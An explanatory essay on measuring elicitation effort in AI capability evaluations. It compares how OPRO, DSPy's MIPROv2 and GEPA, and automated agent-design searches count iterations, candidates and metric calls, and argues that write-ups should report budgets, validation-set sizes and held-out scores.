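# Measuring elicitation effort when software searches for prompts and scaffolds

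## Elicitation, iterations and automated search

Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do after an AI model's training to bring out what the model can do. They rewrite its prompt, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and keep the best, fine-tune it, or build a scaffold, the code around the model that manages its calls, tools, memory and steps. A configuration is one complete, runnable combination of prompts, scaffold and settings. A trained model can run in many configurations, and each test score comes from a particular one.

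Evaluators work on elicitation because a model on default settings often scores below its ability. It may give the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects, or stop with most of its allowance unused. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the gains from elicitation to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

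In its *Best Practice* guide (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to choose a level of elicitation relevant to the evaluation's objective, which for some tests is typical performance rather than the highest possible score. The Network also warns that too little elicitation underestimates a model, and that overfitting elicitation to the evaluator's practice tasks produces a score that will not hold on other tasks.

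### Why a low score needs an effort statement

A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, unless the model cheated or the answers leaked. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not find a configuration that brings it out, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

The ambiguity matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where AI companies have cited weak results as grounds for treating a model as safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that outsiders cannot tell how far the companies' elicitation falls short. When other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, when Anthropic tested it, and 0.51 when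 the independent evaluator METR did. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how wide the gap usually is.

In a controlled comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7, on the harder of two levels, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when failed runs were counted as wrong answers. Even a 14-point gap is large enough to change a reader's conclusions about a model. However, the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two, so scaffold structure may not account for all of the difference. Starace had predicted that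 stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this. Starace also cites an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding benchmark with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

Changing the scaffold can change models' rankings as well as their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Reliability was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark and only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

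*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluation papers, describes a capability claim that doesn't say how the capability was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a list of the elicitation methods and resource limits. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several model reports with that standard and found that detailed elicitation conditions were among the more poorly reported items in all of them.

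Some evaluators state their effort in working time. Starace reports that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their time-horizon study, and less on the rest. Other evaluators count revisions, meaning changes a person makes to a configuration, usually after looking at failures.

### A manual loop

An invented example shows what a reader can learn from a count of revisions. An evaluator has 150 tasks, each a question about a large folder of company files. She sets aside 100 and works with the other 50. On the first run, the model gets 15 right. She reads the 35 failures, notices that many contain the correct answer in the wrong format, edits the prompt to specify the format, and runs all 50 again. She repeats this process for several days.

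| Run | Change | Correct out of 50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting prompt) | 15 | |
| 2 | State the answer format | 22 | Keep |
| 3 | Tell the model not to give up early | 27 | Keep |
| 4 | Add a file-search tool | 26 | Drop |
| 5 | Ask for a check of each answer against the file | 29 | Keep |

She then tests the configuration from run 5 once on the 100 tasks she had set aside, and it gets 51 right. She reports a score of 51% after four revisions. METR (2024) set out this order, with practice tasks first and test tasks last, in its example guidelines for elicitation.

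Her 50 practice tasks are the development set, which contains all the tasks that a person or an optimizer may use while improving a configuration. The validation set is the part of the development set whose scores decide which version to keep. Here the two sets are the same, because she read failures and compared scores on all 50 tasks. She could instead have read failures on 30 and compared scores on the other 20. The 100 tasks she put away are the held-out test set, which is used only for the final reported score. Terms vary between fields. The Network, for instance, uses "tuning set" and "evaluation set".

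A metric call scores one configuration on one task. Her five development runs used 250 metric calls, and the final test used another 100.

The chosen configuration scored 58% on the 50 development tasks, seven points above its held-out score. This difference between a configuration's score on the tasks used to select it and its held-out accuracy is its inflation. Chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap with so few tasks, but a gap in this direction is also expected because she kept whatever did best on those tasks, and some of what she kept did well there by luck. A small development set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples.

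"Four revisions" gives the reader of her write-up a rough idea of three separate things.

- What she spent. Every revision meant a session of reading and editing and another 50 metric calls.
- How thoroughly she looked for improvements. Each revision was an answer to a pattern that she had seen in the failures, so an evaluator who stopped after one would probably have left easy gains behind.
- How often the development tasks influenced a choice. Four times she compared two scores on the same 50 tasks and let the result decide what to keep.

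Spending helps a reader judge whether someone else, such as a malicious user, could afford to match the result. Thoroughness helps them judge whether a low score is close to the model's limit, and the number of choices helps them judge how far to trust any score from the development set. A single count of revisions could stand in for all three only because a person had to carry out every revision, so reading, editing, rerunning and deciding happened together. Even then the count was imprecise, since fixing a typo and building a new tool each counted as one revision.

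### The automated loop

Under the Network's guide, evaluators may iterate on prompts by hand or with an optimizer built on a language model, and should keep the same record of each iteration in either case. But an iteration is one pass of a loop that proposes and tests changes, and it is not the same thing when a program runs the loop.

Most automated searches follow the same four steps. First, a program, usually a language model instructed to improve the current configuration, proposes one or more new ones. Each proposed configuration is called a candidate, whether or not the search keeps it. Second, the software scores each candidate on some or all of the validation tasks. Third, a fixed rule selects which candidates to keep. Fourth, the loop repeats until it has used up the optimizer budget, which is the limit the evaluator sets on metric calls, tokens or money. As in manual elicitation,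 a careful evaluator then scores the final configuration once on a held-out test set.

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact version of this loop. Its optimizer, BudgetAPO, first uses 16 metric calls to measure how much scores vary from task to task, then uses the result to choose a fixed slice of 10 to 30 validation tasks. In each pass, a language model receives the current prompt, its score and up to three tasks that the prompt failed, and writes two candidates. The software scores both on the slice, and a candidate replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. The run ends when the remaining budget is too small for another pass.

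Liu and colleagues cap most of their runs at 250 metric calls. The evaluator in the invented example used the same number on her development tasks and made four revisions. By the formula in the paper, BudgetAPO can use 250 calls to complete 11 passes and produce 22 candidates with a slice of 10 tasks, or 4 passes and 8 candidates with a slice of 25. No person reads the failures between passes. If a person only starts the program, the count of human revisions is zero or one, depending on whether starting it counts as a revision, no matter how many candidates the search produces.

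Counting the program's iterations instead does not restore the old meaning, because an iteration can include almost any number of metric calls. With a slice of 10, a BudgetAPO iteration takes 20. *HERO* (2026), which optimizes prompts for program generation, compares four candidates with the current prompt in each round and starts by scoring every candidate on 50 examples. That takes at least 200 metric calls a round and 1,000 over the five rounds, before any extra evaluations or the final selection. Counting candidates has a similar problem. According to *GEPA in depth*, part of the documentation for the widely used prompt-programming library DSPy, a "light" run of the optimizer GEPA corresponds to 6 candidates but about 1,330 metric calls on a typical small task.

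The same loop can search over scaffolds, where each call may be expensive. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) concerns scaffold searches, which normally run the whole validation set in every iteration. A single task at a computer terminal can occupy its test environment for tens of minutes, so scoring can account for most of the cost of the search. Two searches with the same number of iterations, or even of metric calls, may therefore cost very different amounts.

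An automated search can also use its whole budget without searching thoroughly. Liu and colleagues capped GEPA and BudgetAPO at 250 calls each and found that GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs, against 13% for BudgetAPO. GEPA's first pass over the validation tasks can take several hundred calls, so it may use up the budget before selecting a better prompt. The comparison puts GEPA at a disadvantage because it was designed for larger budgets, and it comes from the developers of a rival method. Even so, a person searching by hand would notice that the prompt hadn't changed, while a reader who sees only "250 calls" in a report could mistake that figure for evidence of a thorough search.

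Automated search also changes how much the development tasks can influence choices. The hypothetical evaluator made four comparisons on 50 tasks, while BudgetAPO, with its smallest slice, can make 22 comparisons on 10. Scores on ten tasks are imprecise. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Liu and colleagues put the standard error of a ten-task score at about 15 points. Even so, the prompt chosen by their selection step beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on held-out tasks. But keeping the best of many scores on one small set inflates the apparent result, and a program can make such comparisons far faster than a person. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) connects this long-known problem to prompt search.

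In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the validation tasks used to select them and 5.2 points on held-out test tasks. The validation results therefore overstated the gain by 2.7 points, about a third of the apparent improvement. Copied answers probably explain little of this overstatement, because 16 of the 19 prompts checked contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark. Seventeen prompts are a small sample, and the gap will differ between tasks and optimizers. A reader could not have worked out the size of the overstatement from the number of iterations.

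### Four ways to report effort

Evaluators who use automated search therefore have to replace or supplement the revision count, and they currently do so in four ways.

Evaluators can document the revisions that people made by hand, along with the reasons for them, their effects and the hours they took. They can also state the optimizer's budget in metric calls, tokens or dollars. They can report the size of the validation set, because the number of tasks behind each choice affects how much luck could have influenced the search. Finally, they can plot held-out scores at several levels of effort, so that a reader can see whether the model was still improving when the evaluator stopped.

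Few authors explicitly defend any of these as the right unit. Most of the case for each has to come from published guidance and study designs, which were often meant to settle some other question.

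## What one iteration contains in OPRO and DSPy

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) is an early prompt optimizer with a loop simple enough to count by hand. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on models that are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The loop is still a useful baseline because DSPy's optimizers MIPROv2 and GEPA each change a different part of it.

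### OPRO

OPRO uses two language models. The optimizer writes instructions, and the scorer uses them to answer the tasks. In the main experiment the tasks came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, and an instruction was usually a short phrase such as "Let's solve the problem."

At each step, the software builds a prompt for the optimizer from the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three randomly chosen example problems. It sends that prompt eight times and collects up to eight new instructions. It then runs the scorer with each new instruction on a fixed sample of training problems. The software adds every new instruction and its score to the history, but later prompts include only the top 20. The run ends when the optimizer stops finding better instructions or reaches a maximum number of steps, which Yang and colleagues set at 200 by default.

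They call the sampled problems training problems, but the sample works as a validation set. It held 3.5% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, or about 261. One step therefore takes up to 8 × 261 = 2,088 metric calls, and a full run takes

8 instructions × 200 steps × 261 problems ≈ 418,000 metric calls.

The run produces up to 1,600 instructions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, the sample was 20% of at most 250 examples, so a step takes at most 400 metric calls and 200 steps take at most 80,000. The scoring effort for "200 steps of OPRO" can therefore differ fivefold within a single paper. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tested the method with smaller models, used 100 iterations and the same 3.5% share of GSM8K, or about 209,000 calls at eight instructions a step.

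The number of steps is also a poor guide to when the search found its result. In one GSM8K run, "Let's do the math!" appeared at step 6, after at most 48 instructions and about 12,500 metric calls, and scored 78.2% on the sample of 261 problems. The top-scoring instruction, which begins "Take a deep breath", appeared at step 107, after roughly another 211,000 calls, and scored 80.2%. A two-point difference on a sample that size could easily be chance, though the gap on the full test set was larger, at 76.3% against 80.2%.

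Counting instructions instead of steps leaves out how much the optimizer learned from earlier scores. Yang and colleagues had the optimizer write 50 instructions in a single step, with only the starting instruction's score to learn from. None of the 50 beat that score of 64.4%. The run that reached 78.2% had tried about as many instructions, but in batches of eight, with the scores from each batch included in the next prompt.

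When Yang and colleagues varied the number of instructions per step, they kept the total number of evaluated instructions constant, not the number of steps. A search with four instructions per step ran for 400 steps, and one with eight ran for 200. Eight instructions per step gave the best results overall.

### MIPROv2

DSPy is built for scaffolds that call a model several times. It treats such a scaffold as a program made of modules, each with its own prompt. One module might write a search query, and another might answer the question from the search results. Optimizing several prompts is harder than optimizing one, because a wrong final answer does not show which module caused it.

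Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, the method behind DSPy's MIPROv2. Where OPRO alternates between writing and scoring, MIPRO writes all its material at the start:

1. The software runs the program on training examples and saves the runs that score well. Each module's inputs and outputs from those runs become demonstrations, which are worked examples to include in its prompt.
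2. A language model writes several possible instructions for each module, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the demonstrations.
3. The search begins. In each trial, a statistical model picks one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every module. The software scores that combination on a minibatch, a small random sample of training examples, and updates the statistical model's estimates of which choices help.
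4. At regular intervals, the software scores the combinations with the best averages on the whole training set.

After a set number of trials, MIPRO returns the combination with the highest score among those that received a full evaluation, so a high score on one lucky minibatch is not enough for a combination to be selected.

Because a trial only combines existing instructions and demonstrations, "number of candidates" could mean either the pieces available to combine or the complete configurations scored. Suppose a program has two modules, and MIPRO prepares ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each. Those 40 pieces allow 100 possible prompts per module and 10,000 combinations across the program, of which the search tries only a fraction. If a write-up gives the number of candidates as 10, that could be the number of instructions per module, and readers would not know how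 many complete configurations the software scored.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues state their budgets as 20 to 50 trials with full evaluation on the training set, depending on the task. With their standard 500 training examples, this is 10,000 to 25,000 metric calls. Optimizers that use minibatches can run more trials within the same budget. If a minibatch held 25 examples, 20 trials would use as many metric calls as one full evaluation, so a budget of 20 full evaluations would allow up to 400 trials, less the calls used by periodic full evaluations.

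The word "trial" has more than one meaning even within the MIPRO paper. In MIPRO, a trial tests a combination of existing text. In MIPRO++, a variant that tunes how the instructions are written, each trial produces a new instruction and tests it. The paper's adaptation of OPRO writes one instruction per module in each iteration and tests them together as one program, so an iteration contains one candidate, compared with up to eight in the original OPRO.

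A metric call can also involve several model calls, because scoring one example requires running the whole program. The programs in the paper make between one and four model calls per run. A budget of 10,000 metric calls therefore means 10,000 model calls for a flower classifier and 40,000 for a program that searches Wikipedia repeatedly to check a claim.

### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the model that writes prompts much more information than OPRO does. OPRO's optimizer mostly receives earlier instructions and their scores, while GEPA's reflection model receives a record of what the program did on particular tasks, along with written feedback such as an error message. GEPA is therefore the closest of the three to a person reading failures.

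Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the development set into training tasks, which supply the feedback, and validation tasks, which decide the winner. GEPA first scores the starting program on every validation task. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of accepted candidates. It favors candidates that have the best score so far on many individual validation tasks, even if their averages are mediocre, because they may contain a useful idea that the overall leader lacks.
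2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of training tasks, three by default.
3. The reflection model reads those runs and rewrites one module's prompt.
4. GEPA runs the rewritten program on the same three tasks. If the score has not improved, it rejects the proposal.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on the full validation set.

The loop continues until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

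Iterations of the same run can therefore use very different numbers of metric calls. With 100 validation tasks, a rejected proposal takes six calls, three for the parent and three for the rewrite, while an accepted one takes 106. According to GEPA's *optimize* reference page, the software by default skips the rewrite when the parent gets a perfect score on the minibatch. Such an iteration uses three calls and produces no candidate.

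GEPA can also merge two successful candidates, taking some module prompts from one and some from the other. Merging is on by default in DSPy, with a limit of five attempts, and off by default in the standalone package, so the default GEPA search differs slightly between the two.

Agrawal and colleagues count rollouts, which are the same as metric calls. Their GEPA runs on the model Qwen3 8B had budgets of 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, depending on the benchmark, and most of these went to validation. They also report that GEPA needed far fewer training rollouts, 79 to 737, to reach its best performance. This count excludes everything after the best prompt appeared. It also excludes validation, on the grounds that validation scores only select candidates and do not inform new prompts. The count is a reasonable measure of how quickly the reflection model learns from examples, but validation rollouts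 cost money too, and someone repeating the search could not know in advance when to stop.

The same choice affects the paper's main comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. The reported "up to 35x fewer rollouts" for GEPA matches a result on an instruction-following benchmark, where GRPO used 24,000 rollouts and GEPA found its best prompt after 678. GEPA's full budget there was 3,593 rollouts, and counting all of them reduces the ratio to about seven.

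### The units side by side

The table lists the units roughly from largest to smallest. It uses the GSM8K setup for OPRO, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' setup for MIPRO, and the default minibatch for GEPA.

| Unit | OPRO | MIPRO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (iteration or trial) | Writes and scores up to 8 instructions | Picks and scores 1 combination | Tries 1 rewrite or merge, or skips |
| Proposal | A new instruction | A new combination of text written earlier | A program with a rewritten prompt, or a merge of two programs |
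| Accepted candidate | No acceptance test; the top 20 stay in the optimizer's prompt | No acceptance test; the best averages go on to full evaluation | A rewrite that beats its parent on the minibatch |
| Minibatch score | Not used | Average over a random sample of training examples | Total or average over 3 training tasks |
| Full evaluation | All 261 sampled problems | All 500 training examples | All validation tasks |
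| Metric call | 1 instruction on 1 problem | 1 program on 1 example | 1 program on 1 task |
| Model call | 1 per metric call, plus 8 a step for writing | 1 to 4 per metric call, plus writing at the start | 1 or more per metric call, plus writing throughout |
| Token | Depends on the problem, instruction and answer | Also grows with the demonstrations | Also grows with the rewritten instructions |

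The metric call is the largest unit in the table that means nearly the same thing in every column. One OPRO step on GSM8K uses 2,088 metric calls, more than the 1,839 that Agrawal and colleagues allowed for an entire GEPA run on AIME, a set of competition math problems.

Even runs with the same number of metric calls can use different numbers of tokens, because the model rereads its prompt on every call. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include demonstrations.

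Some settings also change what a metric call includes. GEPA can cache results, so that scoring the same candidate on the same task again uses no metric call. According to GEPA's configuration guide, there is also an optional refiner, which has a model improve a candidate after an evaluation and then evaluates it again, multiplying the amount of evaluation. Both options are off by default, and a write-up that reports metric calls should state whether either was on.

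### DSPy's three budget settings

A DSPy user must set GEPA's budget in exactly one of three ways: a preset (light, medium or heavy), a number of full evaluations, or a maximum number of metric calls. DSPy converts the first two into metric calls before the search starts.

The presets correspond to 6, 12 and 18 candidates. DSPy calls a module with its own prompt a predictor. For a program with two predictors and 100 examples, DSPy's guide to GEPA gives budgets of about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 metric calls. The heavy preset therefore has three times as many candidates as the light one but only 54% more metric calls.

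The reason is in DSPy's source code, where the preset number is an input to a formula. With *p* predictors and a preset number *n*, the code first calculates a notional number of trials:

trials = the larger of 4 × *p* × log₂(*n*) and 1.5 × *n*, rounded down.

For two predictors, the logarithmic part is larger at all three presets, and tripling *n* adds only about 1.6 to the logarithm. The code then adds up the calls such a search would need, counting one evaluation of the starting program on all the validation tasks, five calls per candidate to create demonstrations, 35 calls per trial, and another full evaluation about every five trials.

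| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset number of candidates | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Notional trials | 20 | 28 | 33 |
| Starting program, 100 tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five calls per candidate | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 35 calls per trial | 700 | 980 | 1,155 |
| Periodic full evaluations | 500 | 600 | 700 |
| **Total metric calls** | **1,330** | **1,740** | **2,045** |

These steps look more like MIPROv2's than GEPA's. GEPA does not create demonstrations, its default minibatch is 3 tasks rather than 35, and it runs a full evaluation when it accepts a proposal, not on a schedule. The formula sets the total, but GEPA uses that total according to its own rules.

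A light run can therefore try more than six candidates. After the first 100 calls on the starting program, 1,230 remain. Ignoring merges and skipped iterations, GEPA could try 205 proposals if it rejected them all, at six calls each, or about 12 if it accepted them all, at 106 calls each. The actual number depends on how often a rewrite does better on three tasks, which nobody knows beforehand.

The budget a preset allows also depends on the program and the data. By the same formula, a light run with two predictors takes 3,130 metric calls if there are 400 validation tasks instead of 100. With one predictor and 100 tasks, it takes 780. Readers can therefore work out the budget from "GEPA, light" only if the write-up also states the number of predictors, the number of validation tasks and the version of DSPy.

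The second option, a number of full evaluations, needs a similar conversion. DSPy multiplies it by the combined number of training and validation examples:

- 10 full evaluations × 50 examples = 500 metric calls
- 10 full evaluations × 400 examples = 4,000 metric calls

With the same setting of 10, the second search gets eight times the budget of the first. The term "full evaluation" is also misleading, because GEPA's full evaluation of a candidate covers only the validation tasks. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* page recommends putting 80% of the data in the training set when there are more than 200 examples. With 400 examples, that leaves 80 for validation, so a budget of "10 full evaluations" would cover 50 passes over the validation set if none of the calls went to minibatches.

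If the user supplies no validation set, DSPy reuses the training tasks for validation and logs a warning that the prompts will overfit to them. Each of those tasks then counts once toward the budget.

The third option limits metric calls directly, so it is the easiest to compare between runs, but its effect still depends on the size of the validation set. The quick-start example in GEPA's code repository uses a limit of 150 calls. With 100 validation tasks, evaluating the starting program would leave 50 calls, enough for about eight rejected proposals. Liu and colleagues' 250-call GEPA runs had the same problem.

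GEPA can also exceed the limit, because the published algorithm checks the budget at the start of each iteration. A proposal accepted near the end can push the total over by most of a validation pass, so the actual number of calls is a better figure to report than the limit.

### The cost of writing prompts

None of DSPy's three settings limits spending on the reflection model, which writes new prompts. This is a separate model, often larger and more expensive than the one that runs the program, and DSPy's guide describes reflection and evaluation as separate budgets. According to the guide, reflection often costs more than evaluation when GPT-4o writes the prompts and the cheaper GPT-4o mini runs the program.

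This mattered less in OPRO, where a full GSM8K run makes 1,600 calls to the optimizer and about 418,000 to the scorer, or one writing call for every 261 scoring calls. GEPA makes one writing call for every six metric calls when it rejects a proposal, and that writing call may include long records of what the program did. MIPRO makes no writing calls during the search because it writes all its instructions beforehand.

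DSPy's guide estimates that a medium run on its two-predictor example involves about 12 rewrites and 12 to 36 calls to the reflection model. The guide seems to treat the preset number as a count of proposals. A medium budget has 1,640 calls left after the starting evaluation. Ignoring merges, that is enough for at least 15 rewrites if GEPA accepts them all and more than 270 if it rejects them all, so a run could make far more than 36 calls to the reflection model.

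The guide also recommends that users who want a hard cap in dollars set the limit on metric calls. This limit can cap the cost of running the program if the cost per call is stable, but it doesn't cap the cost of reflection. According to DSPy's *Optimizers* guide, a single GEPA or MIPROv2 run can cost up to hundreds of dollars in model calls.

DSPy may run the user's metric twice on the same example, once for the overall score and once for feedback on a particular predictor. The second run is easy to overlook, and it adds very little computation when the metric compares two strings. When the metric is a language model grading an answer, however, the user may pay for two gradings.

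### Whether rejected proposals count

Rejected proposals use some of GEPA's budget, because GEPA must run each one on a minibatch before rejecting it. Only some parts of a run's record show these proposals.

GEPA's *experiment tracking* page describes two tables that GEPA can send to a logging service. The candidates table has one row for each accepted candidate. The proposals table has one row for each call to the reflection model, whether or not GEPA accepted the result. An evaluator who counts rows in the candidates table could report 12 candidates for a search that wrote 150 prompts.

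DSPy's documentation is less clear. The list of candidates in the detailed results most likely holds only the starting program and the accepted candidates, although DSPy's guide describes it as "every program ever proposed" and GEPA's FAQ page has a similar description. The list comes with a validation score for each candidate, and in the published algorithm a rejected proposal never reaches validation. The fields of GEPA's result object also suggest this, since they include the total number of metric calls and of full validation evaluations but no count of rejections.

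While the search runs, GEPA prints every proposed prompt to the console. Its event system, which lets users attach their own code to a run, has separate events for accepted and rejected candidates. At the end of a run, GEPA reports the total numbers of iterations and metric calls. Subtracting accepted candidates from iterations gives only a rough count of rejections, because some iterations may have skipped the rewrite.

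The standalone GEPA package also lets users limit proposals directly. Its `optimize_anything` interface, which can search over code and scaffolds as well as prompts, has one setting that caps metric calls and another that caps proposals, "including rejected proposals". GEPA's *EngineConfig* page lists the two as independent settings. None of the three budget options in DSPy's version of GEPA limits proposals directly.

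A limit on proposals is closer to the old count of revisions, since each proposal is one attempt to improve the program. But runs with the same limit can make very different numbers of metric calls. With 100 validation tasks and minibatches of three, 20 proposals take 220 metric calls if GEPA rejects them all and 2,220 if it accepts them all. Both totals include the starting evaluation.

The number of accepted candidates also depends on the acceptance rule, which users can change. GEPA's *acceptance criterion* page gives an example for programs with several objectives, such as accuracy and cost, where a proposal is accepted if it improves on any one of them. A looser rule like this accepts more proposals, and each accepted proposal triggers another full evaluation. Under a fixed budget, the search would then end with more accepted candidates after trying fewer proposals.

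## What one iteration contains in automated agent design

OPRO, MIPROv2 and GEPA usually change the text inside a program that a person has written. Automated agent design also changes the program itself. A candidate may split a task between several models, add a step that checks answers, or reorganize the agent's memory, so each candidate can be a new scaffold as well as a new set of prompts.

A rewritten prompt will nearly always run, but a rewritten scaffold may crash. Search software therefore has to repair some candidates before it can score them, and the repairs may not appear in any count. The cost of a metric call can also change during the search, because a new scaffold may call the model more often than the old one did. (Retries and voting inside a scaffold add to this running cost, which is separate from the cost of finding the scaffold.)

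### Searches that add one agent at a time

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced Meta Agent Search, which later papers usually call ADAS after the title. The models in their experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but other researchers still use the loop as a baseline. A model called the meta agent programs new agents, using an archive of earlier agents and their scores:

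1. The archive can start with a few hand-designed agents.
2. The meta agent describes an idea for a new agent and writes it in code.
3. It goes over the design twice to make sure that the idea is new.
4. The software scores the agent on validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent repairs it, up to five times.
5. The agent and its score go into the archive, whether or not the score is good.

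One iteration adds one agent, but the meta agent may write up to eight versions of that agent's code: a draft, two revisions and five repairs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives pseudocode for the general form of this loop, in which a single line covers sampling, revising and debugging an agent.

On ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations and scored each agent five times on 20 validation puzzles to reduce random variation. The search took 25 × 20 × 5 = 2,500 metric calls. They also ran every new agent five times on 60 test puzzles to show progress over the search, which took another 7,500 calls, three times as many as the search.

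The best agent used an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12. None of these ideas led to high scores when they first appeared. If Hu and colleagues had counted only the iterations that raised the top score, they could have left out work that the final result depended on.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also produces one candidate per iteration, which it calls a workflow, but it chooses which earlier workflow to modify. It stores the workflows in a tree. Each iteration picks either one of the best workflows so far or the blank starting template, with some preference for high scores. A model then edits the workflow's code or prompts, using a record of earlier changes to that workflow and whether they helped. The software scores the new workflow over several runs and adds the result to the tree. The search ends when it reaches a maximum number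 of iterations or the scores converge, so "20 iterations" in a write-up could be a limit that the search never reached.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) applied AFlow with its recommended settings of at most 20 rounds, five validation runs and a "sample count" of 4. The search cost about $44. The sample count is more likely to be the number of top workflows from which AFlow picks one to modify than the number of candidates per iteration. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, give 4 as the default for the number of top workflows in AFlow's code.

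With five runs on each of 100 validation tasks, an AFlow iteration takes 500 metric calls, and 20 iterations take 10,000. Before the first iteration, AFlow sets aside 20% of the dataset for validation, runs the blank template five times on each of those tasks, and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most. On a dataset of 1,000 tasks, this takes another 1,000 calls.

### Searches that branch

According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine selects parent coding agents from an archive, and these modify their own code to produce new agents. The software adds some of the new agents to the archive and discards the rest. An iteration can select several parents and so produce several new agents. Because some are discarded, the size of the archive understates how many agents the search produced.

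The amount of work in an iteration may also change as the search goes on. In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the same model writes every candidate under the same instructions, but the Darwin Gödel Machine uses agents produced by earlier modifications to make later ones. A later agent may read more files or run more tests before it finishes, and its work would still count as one iteration.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the archive lets the search explore several paths in parallel. But candidates written at the same time cannot be based on one another's scores, as with OPRO's single batch of 50 instructions.

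### Population size and candidates per iteration

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of five agents and writes two new ones in each iteration. For each new agent, it picks two parents from the population, favoring high scorers, and gives a model their code and examples of their successes and failures. The software scores the two new agents and keeps the best five of the seven. Existing agents keep their old scores, so only the new ones need metric calls.

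Most of the experiments ran for 15 iterations, enough for 30 new candidates. Scoring each one once on 128 validation tasks takes 30 × 128 = 3,840 metric calls, and the initial population takes another 640. A reader who assumed that every iteration scored the whole population would calculate 9,600 calls for the 15 iterations.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared methods by the number of candidates they evaluated. ADAS and AFlow produce one candidate at a time, so each got 30 iterations. SwarmAgentic kept its default of ten iterations with five candidates each, which gave it the fewest iterations but the most candidates, 50. GRAFT's average test score was 82.0%, compared with 67.1% for ADAS. Both had a budget of 30 candidates, but GRAFT had half as many iterations, so counting only iterations would make it seem to have taken half the effort.

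In *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the software generates one candidate agent per round, much like a person making a revision. A diagnostic model reads the failures, and the software updates a list of known issues and attempted fixes. A model then chooses a few issues to work on and an earlier agent to start from, and changes at most three of that agent's components. The software runs the new agent to see whether the changes helped.

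A search samples 15 training episodes in each of its ten rounds, so it uses 150 in addition to the validation tasks. An episode here is one attempt at an interactive task, such as shopping on a simulated website, and lasts up to 30 steps.

The ten rounds also exclude an earlier step that affects the score, in which ADIAS searches public information about the task for likely requirements and failure modes. When Jiang and colleagues removed this step, the score on the crafting game TextCraft fell from 91 to 61. A round may also produce no progress. In a variant of ADIAS that always built on the latest agent, one TextCraft round only removed a harmful change made in the previous round.

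Jiang and colleagues gave every method the same number of iterations and the same number of episodes. Setting both is safer than setting iterations alone, because another method might run several experiments in each iteration.

### Ten iterations for one method, twenty for the others

Zhou and colleagues used three search methods to improve four published agents for robot tasks, mostly in simulation. Two were versions of ADAS and AFlow that they adapted for robots, and the third was their own method, KDLoop. They ran ADAS and AFlow for 20 iterations and KDLoop for 10, because each KDLoop iteration runs several experiments. They described the resulting budgets as "roughly equivalent in compute".

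In a KDLoop iteration, a model reads notes from earlier iterations and proposes up to three experiments. A second model checks the proposals against past failures. The software runs the remaining experiments in parallel, and another model records the findings. Twenty iterations could therefore test up to 60 changes, compared with 20 for ADAS. Limiting KDLoop to ten iterations lowers its maximum to 30, which makes the comparison fairer than giving every method the same number of iterations.

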